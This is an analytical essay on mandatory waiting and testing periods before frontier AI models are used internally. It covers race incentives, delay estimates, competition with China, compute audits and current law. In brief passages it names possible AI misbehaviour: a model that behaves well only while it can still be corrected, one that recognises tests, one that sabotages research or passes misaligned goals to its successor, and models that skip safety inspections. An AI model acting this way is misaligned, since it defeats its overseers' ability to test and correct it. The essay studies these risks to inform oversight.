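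The study's design limits what it can show about testing. Every participant had a rival, so there is no group without competition to compare them with. Unsafe was also a single option that didn't distinguish between skipping a test and leaving out a safeguard, so even a clear result would have shown only that people in a race neglect safety of some kind.

Studies of AI models in similar situations are even weaker evidence about companies. *Humans Are More Diverse* had seven models play the same game, and they followed very different strategies. Some could recite the rules but couldn't keep track of the race or calculate their expected winnings, and changing the required answer format could change their choices. The findings are exploratory and may partly reflect how well the models do arithmetic.

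In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) comes closer to studying the choice between testing and going ahead. Four AI models had to decide whether to inspect safety evidence before deploying a system. A successful deployment earned 100 points and a failure lost 150. In a selected set of 50 scenarios, all four models always inspected the evidence when doing so carried no point deduction. When the deduction was 60 points, their inspection rates ranged from 18 to 72 per cent.

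Skipping the inspection was sometimes reasonable. If any problem would cause a failure, spending 60 points to avoid losing 150 makes sense only when the chance of a problem is above 40 per cent. But in the wider set of scenarios, raising the stated chance from 10 to 70 per cent increased the inspection rate by at most 21 percentage points, so the stated odds alone don't explain the models' choices. Unlike the race game, this experiment isolates the decision to spend points on verification, but it doesn't include a rival. It also tests how language models respond to a prompt about points, which is very different from how a company decides when to launch.

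## Whether a testing period can be required of every competitor

A developer that tests for longer than its rivals gives up part of its lead, and a law could remove that penalty by making every developer wait. Suppose company A finishes a model 90 days before company B finishes an equally good one, and neither may use its model until 60 days after finishing it. A starts using its model on day 60 and B on day 150, so A is still 90 days ahead. If only A has to wait, its lead shrinks to 30 days. If A had finished only 30 days before B, being the only one to wait would put it 30 days behind.

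Requiring every developer to wait also changes what each one gives up by testing. In the earlier example, testing raised a system's expected value from 70 to 80, but a rival might arrive first. If the developer has to wait anyway, a test that fits within the waiting period takes no extra time, so testing is the better choice however close the rival is. This holds even for the more reliable method, where testing adds only 1, provided the test costs less than that to run.

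The wait has to be equal in practice, though. Suppose the rule covers only models that are more capable than any before them. It would delay A, but B might be exempt because A's earlier model would already be at least as capable as B's. B could then start on day 90, only 30 days after A, and A would have lost two-thirds of its lead.

### When the clock starts

In November 2026, Amodei proposed a legal waiting period to limit *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI models to build better AI models. After training a significantly more capable frontier model, a company would have to wait "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" before using it to improve the abilities of future models (quoted in Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). A government agency could lengthen the period substantially.

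This wait blocks only one use of the model. The company could still sell the model and use it to write ordinary software. The wait also provides time for testing but doesn't require any. Amodei asks for testing in separate provisions. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training or internally deploying a frontier model, and government agencies or licensed organisations would test it. The government could block internal deployment if the risk to the public was unacceptable. But in the quoted wording, the waiting period ends after a number of days, whatever the tests have found.

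Anthropic is trying a shorter period itself. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company may lengthen this period over time. The report presents the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 as a sign of the pressure on AI companies to keep releasing models.

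About three weeks before Amodei's essay, annawang (2026) suggested a stricter rule in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. Developers save many versions of a model during training, and under this rule they would send an outside auditor a *hash* of each version they might want to use. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the model's exact weights. Staff could then use that version only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems of more capable models, such as those involving long tasks, memory or swarms of agents, are harder to bring out in a short test.

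The developer could continue training the same model during the wait. annawang considered prohibiting that too, but thought developers would respond by saving fewer versions for testing, and that better algorithms would accumulate during the wait. The rule would apply to a family of models once any version was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. A developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty. In an emergency, the auditor could let the developer use one named version early, such as a patched model needed to counter another model that was already causing damage.

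Since any change to the weights changes the hash, a developer could not test an early version and then use a later one. But this may also discourage repairs. Suppose testers find a fault on day 8 of a 10-day wait and the repair takes three days. The repaired model needs a new hash and a new wait, so staff can't use it until day 21. If the fault looks minor, a manager may prefer to use the faulty version from day 10. An auditor would need the power to forbid that or to allow a shorter wait for small repairs.

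The podcaster Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would start the testing period much later, at public release. A company could not use a model to build its successor until the public had been using it for at least 90 days. Patel would rely on ordinary use, rather than any particular test, to reveal faults. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, summarises the reasoning. Releasing a powerful model is risky, but letting it build its successor is riskier, so a company should take the smaller risk first. AdamYedidia was largely convinced, but doubted that a public period without trouble would be much evidence that the model was safe to use for AI research. A model that behaved well only while people could still correct it would get through the 90 days easily.

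Patel's rule also leaves companies under competitive pressure to skip testing before release. A company that tests its model for 30 days before releasing it waits 120 days in all, while a rival that releases immediately waits 90. Under annawang's rule, the testing and the wait happen at the same time, so the company that tests loses no time unless it finds a fault.

Patel also wants to stop companies from keeping their best models to themselves. In a passage AdamYedidia reproduces, Patel cites a leaked letter in which the investment fund Situational Awareness estimated that Anthropic's own staff and systems account for about a third of all use of Claude, up from less than 10 per cent in the first half of the year. As AI research becomes more valuable to the companies than selling access, they will have less reason to release anything. Brinton had already proposed, in *If it's not safe for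 the public, it's not safe for AI R&D*, that companies use only publicly released models for internal research, but did not set a fixed number of days.

### What a wait would delay

A 60-day wait sets a company's research back by less than 60 days, because its staff can carry on with the previous model. If each new model lets them work 20 per cent faster than the last, they do as much during the wait as they would have done in 50 days with the new model, so they lose 10 days. If the new model would have doubled their speed, they lose 30.

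Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put Amodei's proposal into the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might speed up its own development. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.) They give the same explanation for the modest result, that research continues with a model only slightly behind the newest. The delay exceeds 60 days because the wait applies to one model after another, and each late model makes the next one later. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, used its model to estimate the delay to two earlier milestones. These are the main estimates:

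| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60 to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months | Lifland |
| 60 to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks | Lifland |
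| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks | Lifland |
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |

The six-week delay in the last row is three times as long as the 14-day waits in the other rows, but Anthropic is postponing one training run, once, while its other research continues. The 14-day figures are based on a wait that applies throughout the period in which AI increasingly does the research, when losing access to the newest AI model slows a developer the most. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the training delay.

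Lifland's estimates for the 60 to 90-day wait assume that the rule would begin in January 2027 and cover every incremental improvement to a model. The second assumption is generous, because Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could make a series of small improvements and use each one immediately. Lifland's figures are also medians of wide ranges.

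All these numbers depend on how the model represents progress. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains how the model dates an early milestone, the point at which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The model once relied on METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete, but the forecasters now prefer *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's engineers. They subtract one from the uplift, estimate how quickly the result doubles, and extend the trend. For example, if AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast today, they will be 2 times as fast after one doubling and 3 times as fast after another.

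ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, shows how much can depend on one assumption. This variant of the model separates two kinds of research judgement. One is judging whether an improvement in a small experiment will survive at full scale. The other is judging whether an improvement in a measured score reflects something of real value, which is harder to train because nobody can easily check the answer. If AI gets better at the second as fast as at the first, the model predicts AI able to outperform top experts in June 2027. If it improves at a sixth of that rate, the date moves to February 2029.

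That 20-month difference is about five times the delay Gould and Bostock found for a 60-day wait. An error in the date would partly cancel out of their estimate, because they compared two runs of the same model, with and without the wait. But if new models speed up research less than the AI Futures Project expects, each wait also causes a shorter delay. Both versions assume that computing power grows on a fixed schedule, so neither allows for a waiting period making investors more cautious, or for a company spending the extra time building data centres.

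These estimates are fairly good news for anyone who mainly wants to protect testing, though people who want to slow AI down have found them disappointing. In the example with the 20 per cent improvement, testers get 60 days with the new model and the company loses 10 days of research. Even a company that waits alone loses fewer days of its research lead than it spends waiting, provided it can still sell the model in the meantime. Anthropic's 14-day trial may therefore delay its research by less than 14 days, which makes it harder to explain why the company didn't choose a longer one.

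### Whether the wait is long enough

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) called the 14-day commitment so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He assumed that Anthropic would build six more generations of Claude before losing the ability to control its models, and that all progress would stop during each wait. The commitment would then delay that loss of control by 6 × 14 = 84 days. That is more than twice the 37 days that Gould and Bostock calculated with a model in which research continues, though the two calculations have different end points.

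Häggström also objected that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors have to do the same. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do. This is hard to answer if you accept his premise about the danger. Anthropic's position, which the race models would predict, makes more sense if you think the danger depends partly on which company is in front.

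Gould and Bostock compare the proposal with Amodei's target. He had written that "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, and 126 days is about a third of a year. Lifland wants much more time, because he doesn't think researchers are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown lasting many years. He still calls the 14-day commitment "non-negligible" and values the practice it gives a company in holding a model back.

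These objections concern the time needed to solve alignment, not the time needed to test a particular model. A 14-day wait would have covered the two weeks METR had with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max but not the three weeks it had with GPT-5. It contains 10 working days, half the EU code's 20. A 60-day wait would leave time for the full 20 working days, a repair and a second round of testing. Neither wait would be long enough to run a laboratory trial with human novices or to observe how an agent behaves over several months of continuous work. Extra days may also reveal very little if they are spent on tests the model recognises.

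In August, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggested a longer wait. Companies would use a model for AI research only after perhaps nine months had passed since it finished training, partly to delay the point at which an AI could sabotage research or align its successor to itself. Nine months would be long enough for almost any test anyone has proposed, and the results would often arrive in time to affect how the company used the model.

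An alternative is to limit how much computing power a company spends on making AI more capable. In an example from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), the share of computing power spent this way falls from 66 to 20 per cent, and more of the computers serve customers. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge such a cap to be about as good as a waiting period or slightly better, though they say this view may change. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a wait has more effect in the long run. Unlike a waiting period, however, a cap might slow every company down without guaranteeing testers any time between the end of training and the start of internal use.

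### Rivals the law does not bind

An American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers, so even a wait that applied equally to every company in the United States would put American companies at a disadvantage to Chinese ones. The size of that disadvantage depends on the length of the wait. Amodei estimates that China's best models are six to twelve months behind. If a 60-day wait delayed American companies by 126 days and Chinese companies not at all, it would use up between a third and two-thirds of the American lead, and a nine-month wait could use up all of it.

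If American AI progress slowed, Chinese progress would probably slow too, because Chinese companies would have less to copy. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues point out that these companies learn by *distillation*, training their own models on the outputs of American ones, and that they may steal algorithms and models. This argument is strongest when China is mostly following, and would weaken if its researchers caught up.

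Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the American lead over China in AI should be measured in computing power, which Parrack expects to matter more than a few months of research. The United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. As AI takes over research, a country with more computers can run more AI researchers and experiments at once, so a large advantage in computing could let it make up lost time. China might pool its computers in a single project while American companies compete, but if four American companies divided the American total equally, each would still have more than twice as much computing power as the Chinese project. A failure of export controls would be a more serious problem for the argument, because the advantage consists of chips that China can't currently buy or make in the same numbers.

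Amodei also relies on those controls. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei says the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and that he asks Congress to pass three bills, one of them on chip security. Mowshowitz agrees. Lifland agrees only in part, because the American lead is much shorter than the slowdown he thinks is necessary. Foreign competition is therefore a weak objection to a testing period of two or three months, but a serious one to a plan that needs several years, unless China joins it.

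### Waiting without testing

A company could let the 60 days pass and test very little. Making every company wait removes the most pressing reason to skip a test, but testing still takes staff and computers. It may also reveal a fault that the company would rather not know about, because it would then have to fix or disclose it. annawang's proposal addresses this by requiring companies to test during the period, with an auditor overseeing the tests. Under Amodei's proposal, a company that let the time pass would still have to complete its risk assessment and submit to outside tests.

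Liability could add some pressure to test carefully. Amodei wants companies to remain responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they comply with AI legislation. Under that rule, a company that waited the full 60 days without looking for an obvious fault could still lose in court. That would help with ordinary harms, but a lawsuit is no use after a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt the company or disable the courts.

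Even thorough testing of a finished model may come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place a model runs, and testers can't learn that from the model alone. Apollo Research wants *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company with the same access as employees. In 2025, METR recommended that developers forecast the abilities of their next model and avoid building one that their safeguards couldn't handle. A waiting period that begins after training serves neither purpose, although the embedded evaluators Amodei also wants could start work long before then.

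Enforcing a testing period also requires checking that the company isn't using the model during the wait. A hash proves which version the developer filed, but not that staff haven't used it. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that enforcing almost any such rule requires audited records of what a company's computers are doing, because the obvious way to cheat is to run the forbidden work on unmonitored machines.

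Dean and Larsen suggest that those records could show who ran each job, on which chips, when and with what data, and which model was used if the job involved answering requests. Software and staff would sort the jobs into those that make AI more capable and those that don't. The company would publish totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of some 30 randomly chosen projects from the second group, and an outside auditor would verify what it published. Dean and Larsen don't think this basic version could withstand a company determined to cheat, but they estimate that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent.

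They also admit that capability research is hard to define. This is a bigger problem for Amodei's rule than for annawang's. An auditor enforcing Amodei's rule would have to decide whether an engineer who asked the new model to speed up a data-processing program was improving future models. Under annawang's, the engineer couldn't use the model for that at all. The broader ban rules out more uses of the model but is much easier to check.

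### What present law requires

Most existing duties take effect when a company releases a model to the public. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay by people connected to the AI Futures Project, describes the main ones. California's SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a report before releasing a frontier model, covering their assessment of catastrophic risks, their evaluations and the role of outside evaluators. New York's RAISE Act will impose the same requirements from the start of 2027. The EU's AI Act requires a company that wants to sell a very large model in Europe to notify the authorities, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and secure it against theft.

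None of these laws sets a minimum number of days for testing. A developer in California has to disclose that it ran evaluations, but it can run them in a week. The closest thing to a protected testing period is the 20 working days that the EU's code of practice gives evaluators, and signing the code is voluntary. Even a company that follows the code does not promise to wait until the evaluators finish before using the model internally.

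Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An annual audit could discourage a company from skipping tests, since the auditor may find out. But a developer that produces a new model every few months will put several into use between audits, and auditing them afterwards doesn't give anyone more time to test them. The audits would do more for testing time if auditors had to record the dates that companies now leave out.

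*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that rules tied to release could make things worse. If a company has to hold a model back from the public but can use it internally, the model may help build a more capable successor while outsiders know little about it. A misaligned model could pass its goals on to that successor, and people might be unable to stop the successor by the time it was due for release. The essay's example is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had used internally for four months and still not released to the public. The essay tentatively advises delaying release only when development and internal use slow down too.

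The essay also describes drawbacks of early release. It gives criminals and terrorists access sooner, and the danger may be greater for biological weapons than for hacking, because biological attacks are harder to defend against. It also lets rivals use the model in their own research or train on its outputs, which shortens the leader's lead. A shorter lead would make Patel's proposal less effective at protecting testing, because companies with rivals close behind have more reason to rush whatever the rule does not cover.

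The US government has already delayed particular models by placing export controls on Claude Fable and restricting the public release of GPT-5.6. It can do this without a new statute, but an order against one company gives its rivals time to catch up. Companies also can't plan their testing around an unexpected order. A fixed testing period for every company would avoid both problems. Amodei wants any federal version to be a minimum that states may exceed. Until Congress or a state passes such a requirement, the only waiting period before a new frontier model can help build the next is the 14 days that Anthropic has imposed on itself, as an experiment it can end at any time.
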